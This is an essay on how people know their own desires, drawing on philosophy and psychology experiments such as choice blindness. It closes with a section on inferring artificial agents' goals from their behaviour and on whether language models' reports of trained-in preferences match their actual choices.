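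Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler suggests why this matters. The gambler has resolved never to gamble again and is now standing in front of a casino. A friend can treat his resolution as evidence that he will walk past. The gambler can't rely on it for reassurance in the same way, because it is only as strong as his present commitment not to gamble, so he still has to decide whether to gamble.

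### Wants that reasons do not settle

Moran's account fits a career change much better than it fits thirst. He accepts that some desires, such as those that come with hunger or exhaustion, are not answers to any question about what is worth wanting, and he says that a person must simply deal with them, as he would with a broken leg. But a thirsty man who says that he wants water is expressing a desire as his own, not reporting an obstacle he has run into, and he doesn't need to have reasoned his way to that desire first.

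Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, argues that the difficulty extends beyond bodily needs. A person may judge it better to cycle to work and still want to drive, or judge it a bad move to tell his boss what he thinks and still want to. Moran himself allows that someone can want to do something *because* it is trivial and disgusting, and acknowledge the desire as his own. So a desire can conflict with someone's judgement of what is good without being alien to him.

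Alex Byrne raises another problem in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), an exchange with Matthew Boyle. People often know what they believe without making up their minds, because their minds are already made up. Byrne knows he believes that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii because he recalls that Obama was born there, without weighing the evidence again. The same seems true of Ben, who has wanted new skates for months. Boyle had argued earlier that anyone who can understand speech must be able to know his beliefs by making up his mind. He concluded that Moran's kind of self-knowledge is a fundamental part of any complete account, even if we know our appetites in some other way. Boyle may be right about belief, but most of the desires in question here are ones people already have.

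Webber's main argument is that a person can't learn what he wants only by asking whether things are desirable. If "desirable" means good, the answer won't reliably tell him what he wants, as the man who would rather drive shows. If it means attractive to him, Webber thinks he must already know some of his desires to answer. To decide whether a new job is attractive, he has to consider how much he wants a shorter commute or dislikes working alone. Deliberation could then give him new knowledge of his desires, but only because he already had some other way of knowing them.

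According to Webber, this other way can't be observation, because then anyone with the same evidence could deliberate equally well about what attracts the agent. Such evidence is also ambiguous. In Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, Daniel takes his cats to the Seine to drown them because he wants to prove that he isn't sentimental. Although he has thought about how he treats the cats, he hasn't realised how much he wants to go on looking after them, and at the water's edge he finds that he can't drown them.

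Webber's better answer, taken from Sartre, is that we usually experience our desires in how the world seems to us. To someone who wants to get to work on time, the alarm clock sounds like a demand to get up. A glass of water looks inviting to someone who is thirsty, and a man running for a tram sees it as something to catch. A person can therefore learn what he wants by attending to how things seem to him, without having to look inside himself. Daniel could have thought about his cats and noticed how appealing he found them.

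This is plausible, and it applies to thirst as well as to careers. It also weakens Webber's own argument against Moran. If a long commute can strike a man as dreary because he dislikes travelling, he can take its dreariness into account without knowing that he dislikes travelling. His desires would affect his conclusion without being premises in his reasoning. But Webber would still be right that the man did not create these desires by deliberating, and that he can become aware of them before he has decided anything.

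### Speaking from a want

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that when a child learns to say "it hurts", the words take the place of crying. Several philosophers have developed this idea into an account of how people speak about their own minds. David Finkelstein rejects the view that a person first detects his state of mind and then reports it. He also uses Wittgenstein's idea to explain what makes a state conscious. A person is consciously angry, for example, if he can express his anger just by saying that he is angry. When Moran's woman in therapy says that she feels betrayed, she expresses only her acceptance of what her analyst told her.

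Ryle had already compared avowals to other behaviour that comes from a desire, but he had trouble explaining how they could also be true. Dorit Bar-On deals with this by distinguishing what a person does in speaking from what his sentence means. When Jim says "I want some tea", his sentence means that Jim wants some tea, and it is true exactly when Pam's sentence "Jim wants some tea" would be true. But in saying it, Jim expresses the desire itself, as he would by reaching for the cup, while Pam's sentence can express only her opinion about Jim. Bar-On allows that a person can also avow a desire silently, in thought.

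This account suits appetites particularly well, since a thirsty man can voice his thirst without having reasons for it. It is less clear why the avowal should count as *knowledge*, since a groan also expresses pain, but nobody thinks it is knowledge about pain.

Jim's avowal differs from a groan because he understands the sentence, believes it and can reason from it. It is also no accident that he is right, because his desire for tea led him to say he wanted some. Many philosophers would count such a belief as knowledge even if Jim could give no evidence for it. Tyler Burge uses the word "entitlement" for a warrant that a person can have without being able to explain it. Bar-On suggests, among other things, that the desire itself could warrant what Jim says.

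The expressive view will not satisfy someone who thinks that knowledge requires reasons one can produce. A defender of inner sense may also ask how it differs from his own view, on which a desire causes a true belief about itself. One answer is that Armstrong's scanner could work perfectly on a desire that Jim could not voice. Moran's imaginary expert on herself has something like a perfect scanner, but she still seems to lack something. On the expressive view, she lacks the ability to voice her desires. This helps the dispositionalist, because being able to voice a desire is very close to being disposed to voice it.

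### Issa and the ice cream

Marcus illustrates the difference between having information about a desire and acting on it with three stories about a woman named Issa. In one, she is hungry and asks her roommate, Rudy, what she wants to eat. He tells her she wants ice cream, because whenever she asks this question, she is glad if she eats ice cream and realises she made a mistake if she eats anything else. Based on this evidence, Issa picks up the scoop and goes to the freezer.

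In another story, Issa is listless and goes to the freezer because ice cream has cured her listlessness before. In the last story, she wakes in the middle of the night craving a bowl of ice cream, tosses and turns for a while, and marches to the kitchen.

Marcus thinks that only the woman who wakes at night is acting on a desire for ice cream in the ordinary sense. When Issa listens to Rudy, she might say she is opening the freezer because she wants ice cream, but we would understand her differently if she added that this was at least what Rudy thought. She is acting on his advice about what will please her, and Marcus says she is not "inside" her desire. She might even need willpower to follow the advice, since the thought of ice cream doesn't move her.

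Marcus makes the same objection to accounts on which people learn their own desires by inference. Issa could follow Byrne's rule and infer that she wants ice cream from the fact that it would be desirable, but this conclusion would not give her the agent's point of view on the desire either. The self-interpretation Lawlor describes can be useful when a person has lost touch with a desire, because it may lead her back to it. Marcus compares it to a ladder that she no longer needs once she gets there.

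Marcus also disagrees with Moran about appetites and other desires connected with pleasure. Issa wakes up and enjoys the thought of eating ice cream, without concluding that it is worth pursuing. Marcus thinks this enjoyment is a faint version of the pleasure of eating ice cream. Her desire *is* this pleasant way of imagining it, so she doesn't need to infer what she wants.

The comparison with Rudy's advice is persuasive, but it does not show that a dispositional analysis leaves anything out. When Issa relies on Rudy, the thought of ice cream does not attract her or move her towards the freezer. On a mixed analysis, we would expect her to have both of these dispositions, among others, if she wanted ice cream. A dispositionalist can therefore deny that she wants any yet, although she would enjoy it if she had some. Marcus says that Rudy may give her knowledge of what she wants, but he can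 say this partly because he thinks the central sense of "desire" concerns what would actually satisfy her. For the case to be a problem for the mixed analysis, the thought of ice cream would have to delight Issa and send her to the freezer, while she still knew that she wanted it only because Rudy had told her. It is hard to imagine this without also imagining that something else had gone wrong with her.

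In Marcus's example of a repressed belief, a man believes that his sister has cut off contact with him but can't face it, and he talks at length to a cousin about how close he and his sister are. When the cousin doubts him, he flies into a rage, and then realises that his rage is a sign that the cousin is right. He can now act on the fact that he *believes* he and his sister are no longer close, as his cousin can. But as long as he represses the belief, he can't act for the reason that they are no longer close. This difference is real, and it lies in what he is able to do.

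### Symptoms and the attitude itself

Neil Roughley thinks that longer lists of effects can't solve the problem. He agrees that someone who wants a thing typically pursues it, notices it and takes pleasure in the thought of it, and he calls this group of effects the "optative syndrome", after the grammatical mood for wishes. In his view, these are symptoms of wanting, and wanting is an attitude that explains them and need not motivate a person at all. He argues that definitions by effects distort the primarily first-person and practical character of wanting.

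Schroeder also thinks that action and pleasure are symptoms, but he looks for the underlying state in the brain's reward system. This would not satisfy Roughley, because a fact about dopamine, like a fact about what Jim tends to do, is not a fact from Jim's point of view. When Jim says that he wants tea, he is not offering a theory about the cause of his behaviour. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner came close to treating such remarks as theories. He suggested that "I was on the point of going home" might be equivalent to saying that one had observed events in oneself that usually come before going home. Most people would find this an odd account of what they meant. Roughley thinks that Armstrong's account of how people are aware of their purposes has a similar fault, and that Moran is surprisingly close to the behaviourists when he compares an appetite to a broken leg.

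Roughley is right that a person who expresses a desire is not normally describing symptoms, but it doesn't follow that the desire is something more than his dispositions. People can think about the same fact in very different ways, as when a woman says "I am bleeding" and a nurse records it on a chart. Moran himself insists that "want" and "believe" have the same meaning when we use them of ourselves and of others, since otherwise a person's avowal could not conflict with what an observer had found out about him. If Jim and Pam are talking about the same state, the fact that Jim avows it while Pam only describes it doesn't show that her description is incomplete.

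### Adding the agent's point of view to the list

Derek Baker argues that a person's judgement about what he wants most can help to make itself true, so Jim's judgement can do more than describe his desires. A woman may be torn between spending her savings on a long trip and spending them on a piano. If she concludes that she really wants the piano, she may stop reading about trains and start measuring the living room, and her desire for the piano may become the stronger one partly because of her conclusion. Pam could make the same judgement about the woman, but it would not have this effect unless the woman heard about it and accepted it. The effect has limits, since nobody can stop being thirsty by judging that he would prefer to work.

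A dispositionalist can accept all of this. He can say that the woman's judgement changed what she was disposed to do and think about, and that being open to such change is a further disposition. His best reply to the other examples is similar. People who want something are normally disposed to say so without evidence, to see something in it, to give it as their reason for acting, and to lose interest if they find out that it isn't what they thought. The radio man, Moran's woman in therapy and Issa with her roommate all lack some of these dispositions. If we include them, a complete list of Jim's dispositions will show that he is not estranged from his desire for tea. Schwitzgebel's version can already include them, because it covers dispositions to think and plan as well as to act and feel.

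To show that these dispositions leave something out, a critic would need two people who were alike in *all* of them, one of whom wanted tea from the inside while the other merely found the want in himself. Both would say "I want some tea" without checking anything, look forward to it, and lose interest on hearing that the only tea in the building was ten years old. It is hard to see what it could mean to say that one of them is nevertheless estranged from his desire.

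The critic might do better to ask how the dispositionalist has described the items on his list. One item is acting on the desire, and knocking the kettle's switch with a shaking hand doesn't count as that. To rule out such deviant causal chains, we naturally say that Jim must switch the kettle on *because he sees a reason to*. Smithies and Weiss would add that desires give a person reasons, which is different from causing him to move. If nobody can explain seeing or having a reason in terms of causes and effects alone, then the longer list includes the agent's point of view only because its author has used words that already describe it. This would be a serious problem for Armstrong, who hoped to define the mind by what it causes. It would matter much less to someone like Schwitzgebel, who is content to describe a person's dispositions in ordinary psychological language.

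## When is the agent wrong about what he wants?

Suppose that before his letter of appointment came, Owen told a friend that he wanted to run his department more than anything, that he wanted to because he liked managing people, and that the job would make him happy. He could have been wrong in four ways. He might not have wanted the job at all, or he might have wanted it less than he wanted to be home by six. He might have wanted it because of his father's questions instead. And he might have been miserable once he got it.

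Only mistakes about whether he wanted the post, and how much, are strictly mistakes about his desire for it. A man can know that he wants something without knowing what made him want it, just as he can know that he has a headache and wrongly blame the wine. To know whether the post will make him happy, he has to know about the post as well as about himself. Psychologists have found many mistakes that people make about themselves, so we need to ask which kind each experiment shows.

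### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

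In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the frequency of the related answer, in this case Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. But the students said they named Tide because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses much as an onlooker would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

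These are mistakes about why people made their choices. Nobody asked the shoppers which pair they wanted, but they could presumably have pointed to it if asked.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that the shoppers were wrong about why they chose as they did. People usually inspect a row of goods from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before it and prefers the new pair unless it is worse, she will end up with the pair on the right, and she will have chosen by quality, as she says. They compare her to someone who looks at apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be silly to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. This is a plausible explanation of the effect of position, but the shopper was still mistaken if she thought her pair was better made, and she did not mention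 the rule that led her to it.

Antony (2014), in *Degraded conditions*, suggests why she didn't. Since the pairs were identical, shoppers had no good reason to prefer one, and any reason they gave was going to be wrong. Antony compares this to testing people's colour vision in dim light. People may know their reasons well when they have some, and guess only when they look for a reason and find none. She admits that this would be hard to test, because the experimenter would have to know a person's real reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection.

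An invented reason for a choice therefore does not by itself show that a person is ignorant of what she wants. But people often want one thing for the sake of another, and then a mistake about the reason is also a mistake about what they want. If Owen wants the post only to win his father's approval, but thinks he wants it for the work, he has overlooked his desire for approval and perhaps credited himself with an interest in the work that he doesn't have. The stocking experiment does not test this, since no shopper took the right-hand pair in order to own something from the right.

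### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, seem to have found people mistaken about a preference itself. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some rounds the experimenter then appeared to hand over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of these he used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such rounds (13 per cent), and in no more than 26 per cent when later reports of having noticed are included.

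Most participants explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and sounded as confident as when there was no trick. Some praised features that only the new face had. A few gave reasons that fitted only their real choice, such as the woman's smile, when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. The researchers called the effect "choice blindness".

If these people really had not noticed the switch, they were wrong about which face they had preferred a few seconds earlier, and so about why they had preferred it. But they may have been right about which face they preferred as they spoke. The choice may have been close, and they may have come to prefer the new face after studying it and finding it attractive.

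Later researchers have also questioned whether people fail to notice the swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports an experiment in which 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer, which sometimes then showed them the one they had rejected. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. After the researchers explained the trick and gave them a sheet showing all the pairs, they picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they had let pass, and rarely picked an unswapped pair. Whether or not they had objected, their pupils had widened at the wrong pictures, as pupils do when people are surprised. Ten participants never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

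The results were less clear with faces. In a second experiment, 23 people later picked out only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass, although their pupils had widened at those swaps too. People may also behave differently when a person hands them a card, since they have to doubt either their memory or the experimenter. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment showed participants had not simply been afraid to speak up.

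How much people trust the experimenter affects whether they object to a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) staged a computer crash in the middle of the task and had an actor handle it either confidently or ineptly. At the next swap, 44 per cent of those who had seen the inept handling objected, against 11 per cent of those who had seen the confident handling, though the difference later faded. Attention also matters. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (2013) reports that people detected 80 per cent of the swaps when an expert had guided them through a description of how they had chosen.

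Many participants therefore still knew what they had preferred, or could recover it with help. People also seem harder to fool about things they already have views on. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a study in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and caught about 85 per cent of the swaps. These experiments are good evidence that people invent reasons, but weak evidence that they are wrong about what they want now.

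### Interpreting oneself

Carruthers uses such inventions to support a general theory of self-knowledge, which he summarises in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (National Humanities Center, 2011). People have a faculty for working out what others think and want from what they see and hear. Carruthers holds that we know our own thoughts by turning the same faculty on ourselves. On this view, Jim just has more evidence than Pam does, because he can also interpret his own inner speech and mental images.

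Carruthers's theory is close to Ryle's view and to Lawlor's account of Katherine. But Katherine knows that she is interpreting herself, whereas in his theory the interpretation usually happens so quickly that it seems to Jim that he is simply saying what he wants.

Psychologists use the word "confabulation" for an explanation someone invents without realising it. Michael Gazzaniga found a case among patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. He showed the word "walk" to the right half of one patient's brain, and the patient got up. The left half, which controlled his speech, had not received the word. When Gazzaniga asked where he was going, the patient said he was going to get a Coke. He had apparently inferred what he must want from the fact that he was walking, without realising that he was guessing. He was wrong about why he got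 up. He may also have been wrong about wanting a Coke, although he could easily have wanted one as soon as he thought of it.

Carruthers argues that if self-interpretation can feel just like direct knowledge, the feeling of directness is no evidence that we ever know our attitudes directly. This seems right, but it doesn't show that we never do. Antony suggests that people introspect their reasons when they have them and use theory when they don't. On her view, Gazzaniga's patient and the shoppers had to interpret themselves because they found nothing by introspection, while Jim does not have to. Carruthers can reply that one method is simpler than two, and that people with two would surely notice when they switched. The confabulation experiments can't settle this by themselves, because the experimenters chose situations where people were likely to lack the right answer. Nisbett and Wilson,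 for example, say they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they add that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect.

Carruthers rejects another defence of self-knowledge, that Jim knows directly what he wants, whatever his brain is doing, because he makes no conscious inference. Philosophers say something similar about seeing a cup, which a person does directly even though his visual system does a lot of work. Carruthers objects that the traditional claim was that we know our own thoughts in a very *different* way from other people's. Pam may see at a glance that Jim wants the last biscuit, and she makes no conscious inference either.

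Even if Carruthers is right, Jim's belief that he wants tea may be very secure. He has a dry mouth, an inviting image of a cup, and the words "tea would be nice" running through his head, and it would be hard to misinterpret all three. So the theory is a much stronger challenge to the idea that Jim has a special way of knowing what he wants than to the idea that he is usually right about it.

### How much does he want it?

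Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments in which people behaved as if a motive had changed in strength but did not report the change. In one, Valins and Ray showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes and played a sound that the participants believed was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up at a slide that warned of an electric shock, but not at slides of snakes. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but thought them meaningless. Yet the two groups did not differ in how frightened of snakes they said they were.

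Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the researchers who had run such studies to ask how closely each person's report matched his behaviour. Only three still had the data and could calculate the correlation, which was close to zero in all three cases.

Fear of a snake is at least close to a desire to keep away from it, so the participants seem to have misjudged how strong a desire was. But if Burdman is right that a desire can be strong in several ways, they may have reported correctly how frightened they felt, while the distance they kept from the boa measured how much the fear held them back. The experiment shows that one is a poor guide to the other, which is a problem only for someone who claims to know both by introspection.

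Everyday comparisons give a better reason to doubt the agent. In Heathwood's broad sense of "want", how much a person wants something depends on what he would choose it over, and he cannot tell that from a feeling. The man who promised to help Ken made the mistake of judging by feeling. People also revise such judgements by looking at what they have done. Lawlor imagines that if Katherine never makes up her mind about a second child, she may one day say "I wanted it, but not enough." She would be inferring how much she had wanted a second child from not having had one, and her husband could make the same inference.

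### Will getting it please him?

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. With nobody watching, each woman then picked a poster to take home.

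Of the 21 women who had written about their studies, 20 (95 per cent) took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 (64 per cent) who had analysed their reasons. A researcher telephoned them an average of 25 days later and asked, among other things, whether they had hung the poster up and how much money they would want for it. On a combined satisfaction scale with an average of zero, the women who had analysed their reasons scored −0.26 and the others scored 0.26.

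Wilson and his colleagues think that it is easier to say what is good about a funny cat poster than about a Monet, so the women who had to give reasons came to like the cats better, and their usual taste returned when they stopped thinking about reasons. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers reached by telephone only six women who had analysed their reasons and taken a humorous poster. These six were the least satisfied, but they had chosen their posters themselves and may already have differed from the others.

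On the day of the choice, the women who had analysed their reasons rated the posters they took as highly as the other women rated theirs. So they were probably right about what they wanted then but wrong about what they would go on liking. In an earlier study, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler 1991), students who analysed their reasons for liking different strawberry jams agreed less with experts about which were best. That is weaker evidence of a mistake, because a student may like a jam that experts don't.

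The poster study suggests a risk in trying to find out what one wants by considering what is desirable about it. Someone who considers only what is easy to put into words may give himself a desire that is real but will not last. The researchers expect little trouble with something like a can opener, whose merits are easy to state. They also cite evidence that people who focus on their feelings without explaining them do not disrupt their attitudes in this way, which gives some support to Ashwell's advice to notice how the thought of a thing moves us.

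People can also misjudge how they will feel about things they have wanted for years. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported that junior academics expected to be much happier in the first few years after getting tenure than after being refused it. But among academics who had been considered for tenure in recent years, those who got it were not noticeably happier than those who did not. The study compared different groups of people, so it did not show that any particular person had been mistaken. Linda Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that researchers in such studies often ask people to predict how they will feel about an event but later ask how they feel in general, which makes the predictions look more exaggerated than they are. Even if the junior academics were wrong about how they would feel, nobody would conclude that they did not want tenure.

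Whether a disappointed person was wrong about his desire depends partly on how we define desire. If wanting the post meant being disposed to enjoy having it, Owen would be wrong to say he wanted a post he would not enjoy. He could be right on Smithies and Weiss's version, which concerns how the *prospect* strikes a person. I think their version is better here, since people do want things that disappoint them, and Berridge's work with animals suggests that wanting and liking can occur separately. Their version also means that Owen has no special authority about whether he will enjoy the job, and someone who has run a similar department for ten years and knows him well might make a better prediction.

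### When a friend knows better

Sometimes another person seems to know better than the agent himself whether he has a desire at all. Peterson points out that he could learn that he wants a certain woman's affection by noticing that he stutters around her and goes out of his way to get her attention. A psychologist could also tell him this.

Suppose a man in this position sincerely denies that he wants anything of the kind. His friend has heard the stutter, and has noticed that he moved his lunch hour to match the woman's and that he goes quiet when the woman mentions her husband. He says that he has always been shy, that the canteen is less crowded at one, and that he had a headache. The friend sees that one desire would explain all three, and she has no reason to be embarrassed by it.

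A therapist may have heard the man talk for many hours, including about daydreams whose point he has missed. But she may also have a theory to defend. If she takes his agreement as confirmation and his denial as resistance, nothing he says can count against her interpretation. A dispositional definition is useful here because we can use it to work out what other evidence to look for. If the woman moved to another building, and he neither minded nor found reasons to go there, that would be good evidence that his friend and his therapist were both wrong.

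Lawlor describes Charles Taylor's view that how people interpret their emotions helps make those emotions what they are, and that their desires are closely tied to their emotions. If Taylor is right, a patient who accepts his therapist's suggestion that he wants revenge may come to want revenge partly because he accepted the suggestion. His agreement would then be weaker evidence that the therapist was right.

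Suppose, though, that he wanted revenge all along. If he believes this only because his therapist says so, he may know it, but he relies on her evidence, as his wife could. Lawlor thinks it is probably uncontroversial that people can learn of truly unconscious desires only by some sort of inference. The therapist may be right more often than her patient, but that doesn't give either of them the kind of knowledge that Jim has of wanting tea. A doctor with an excellent scan of a broken leg may know more about it than the patient does, but she doesn't know about it by feeling it. Until the therapist's patient can say that he wants revenge without relying on what she told him, he is estranged from the desire, like the woman in Moran's example.

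People also disown desires they know they have. A man who hopes his brother's business will fail may feel this hope plainly, be ashamed of it, and say "that's not what I really want." If he means that he has no such desire, he is wrong. More probably he means that he doesn't stand by it and won't act on it, which may well be true. He knows about the desire without being told, and a friend who took his words literally would know less about it than he does.

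### Greater security or a distinct way of knowing?

This evidence mainly weakens the agent's claim to know his desires more securely than an observer does, and it weakens that claim much more for some desires than for others. It gives hardly any reason to doubt a man who says he wants tea or wants his headache to stop. His self-knowledge is much less secure when he says how much he wants one thing compared with another, names the further desire behind an ambition, or denies wanting something he would be ashamed to want. An observer who knows him well may be more reliable than he is about any of these.

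The idea that the agent has a distinct way of knowing what he wants is easier to defend, since mistakes don't count against it, as Byrne's example of the anxious people showed. The friend who noticed the stutter had to watch for weeks, whereas the man, if he ever admits to himself what he wants, probably won't cite the stutter as his evidence. But he often seems to guess at what caused a desire, as an onlooker would. He may have some advantage even there, since Newell and Shanks cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could.

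Carruthers's theory is a more serious threat to the idea that Jim has a distinct way of knowing his own desires than any of the experiments. It implies that he and Pam use the same faculty to know what he wants, even when he wants tea. If a distinct way of knowing requires a different faculty, then Jim has none on this theory. If it requires only evidence that nobody else can have at first hand, such as his own mental images, he still has one.

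## Can an artificial agent's goals be read from its behaviour, and do its own reports add anything?

Jim can at least draw on mental images and feelings, but an artificial agent may have no conscious images or feelings. If it has none, whether it could want anything depends on what a definition of wanting requires besides behaviour.

### Desires without feelings

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call a dispositional account "wide" if it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, and "narrow" if it doesn't. A narrow account can still go beyond outward behaviour and include dispositions to make plans or pay attention. Stalnaker's definition of desire is narrow, while Schwitzgebel's is wide because it includes a disposition to feel good when his daughter succeeds.

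They apply both accounts to language agents. A language agent combines a large language model (a neural network that produces text) with a program that calls the model repeatedly and keeps files of observations, plans and goals. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed this goal to the language model along with a summary of recent events, and the agent then invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

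Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on a narrow account of desire, this agent wanted to hold the party. Its desire was the state of having a sentence about the party in its file, because that state disposed it to do whatever its observations suggested would bring the party about. If no program ever opened the file, having the same sentence in it would not be a desire. The Smallville agents also consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new, and some philosophers count such effects on attention as part of desire.

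Wide accounts give a different answer if the agent is not conscious. A theory that defines desire by pleasure implies that such an agent wants nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take Schwitzgebel's theory of belief to imply that the agent is a borderline believer. His similar theory of desire would presumably imply that it "kind of" wanted the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer narrow accounts, partly because they can conceive of an agent whose moral desires move it to act out of duty, without pleasure. This argument is not very persuasive, since a parent who goes to a school meeting out of duty may want to go only in Heathwood's broad sense, which is the sense that narrow accounts suit, despite the names. They also argue that we could know that visiting aliens had desires while we were still unsure whether they were conscious. That seems true, but we might be assuming that creatures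 who behaved much like us would find some things appealing.

So the Smallville agent may have a goal in the broad sense even if nothing appeals to it, and the broad sense is the one that matters for predicting what an artificial agent will do.

### Rewards that fit the same conduct

The Smallville agent's goal was written in its file, where an observer could read it. But much of what a language model is disposed to do comes from training, which produces billions of numbers rather than a written statement of goals. An observer may therefore have to start from the model's behaviour.

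In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and the system learns a policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, that earns a high total. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem in 2000. Inverse reinforcement learning begins with the policy and looks for a reward function that the policy would maximise. A reward function fits if, in every situation *s*,

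*Q(s, the observed action) ≥ Q(s, any other action)*

where *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as it usually does.

Many reward functions pass this test. Suppose a robot always rolls to a charger at the east end of a corridor. It might get 10 points for reaching the charger, or 20, or lose a point for every moment it spends away from it. It might instead be rewarded for reaching the east wall, where the charger stands. Its reward could even be zero whatever it does, since it then couldn't do better by going elsewhere.

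Moving the charger could show whether the robot is after the charger or the wall, much as further offers separated the explanations of what the man would pay for his raffle ticket. But no such test can distinguish a reward of 10 points from one of 20, or rule out a reward of zero. Ng and Russell therefore favoured reward functions on which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin and, other things being equal, those with smaller rewards. These criteria are sensible, but they come from the observer, not from the robot's behaviour.

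### Goals and mistakes

Ng and Russell's test assumes that the agent does what best serves its own goals. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in 2018. They divided an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour, well or badly. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

Take a program that always chooses A when it could have B. At least three combinations of reward and planner would explain this.

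| Reward for A | Reward for B | How the program chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | It takes the option with the higher reward | A |
| 0 | 1 | It takes the option with the lower reward | A |
| 0 | 0 | It takes A whatever the rewards are | A |

An agent that chooses A over B could be a competent agent that likes A, an agent that likes B and gets it wrong every time, or an agent that cares about neither. The first two explanations are almost equally simple, so simplicity, which scientists often use to choose between theories that fit the same data, gives little reason to prefer either. We can turn the competent agent that likes A into the bungling agent that likes B by reversing both the rewards and the rule for choosing. In a computer program this would take only a few extra symbols, whether the program made one choice or a million.

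Armstrong and Mindermann proved that absurd explanations of this sort are always about as simple as the simplest possible explanation. They also argued that our usual explanation, that a person has ordinary wants and human weaknesses, is probably more complicated. It has to specify which of his actions were mistakes, and his behaviour does not contain that information. Preferring the simplest explanation might therefore lead us to a false one.

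"Behaviour" here means the agent's whole policy, which is everything it would do in any situation, and so a complete list of its dispositions to act. The man with the raffle ticket was hard to interpret because the observer had seen too little, but an observer who knows the whole policy has all the behavioural evidence there could be.

A defender of the behavioural analysis can answer that there is nothing left to find out, because the program is not disposed to get B and so, on Stalnaker's definition, doesn't want B. This seems right about a program that would choose A whatever the circumstances, and the suggestion that such a program secretly likes B seems to have no content.

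It seems less satisfactory for people, whose mistakes can be just as regular. A poker player may want to win and still call far too often, although he knows the odds. We think he wants to win partly because he curses when he loses and is delighted when he wins. A mixed analysis counts these reactions, but an artificial agent may not have any. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to the curses too, since we have to assume that cursing is a sign of disappointment. People readily assume this about each other because they react in similar ways themselves, but they have much less reason to assume it about a program.

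### Training a preference in through choices

Language models learn from text written by people, which is full of sentences beginning "I want", so a model asked what it wants can produce such sentences whether or not they are true of it. To test its reports, we need a case where we already know what it wants.

Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such cases by training models to make choices that followed hidden preferences. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this with open models. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between things of one type. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines that differ in five attributes, including noise and price. Each attribute has a randomly chosen weight, and a machine's value to Samsa is the weighted sum of its scores.

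Suppose that only noise and price matter, and that Samsa's weights are −3 for noise and −1 for price. A quiet, expensive machine with a noise score of 0.2 and a price score of 0.9 is worth −1.5 to him (−3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.9). A loud, cheap machine that scores 0.7 and 0.1 is worth −2.2, so he should take the quiet one. The researchers train the model on many such pairs, rewarding only the right choice and never mentioning the weights. In a separate conversation, they ask the model to state the weights as numbers. The model can't guess them from common sense about washing machines, because they are random, and it can't look back at its earlier choices, because the conversation is separate.

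*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel 2026) gives correlations of .54 and .50 between the weights that models reported and the weights they actually used in Plunkett's experiments. A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for a little under a third of the variation in the weights, which is far from perfect but much better than guessing. Plunkett also found that training made the models' reports more accurate, even about decisions outside the training.

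Atkinson and colleagues show that a model's reports can differ greatly from its choices. Early in training, their largest model's choices matched the intended weights with a correlation of .82, but its reports matched its own choices at only .25. Later in training these figures rose to .92 and .83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models of the same family learned to choose about as well but never came to report accurately, and the reports of two of them ended up negatively correlated with their choices. For most of these models, choices were much better evidence of the weights than reports were.

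Reports and choices can also agree without either depending on the other. Before any training on the characters, every model except the smallest described its own choices more accurately than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. The assumption that most people dislike noise would lead a model to choose quiet machines and also to report that noise matters, which a stranger would guess too.

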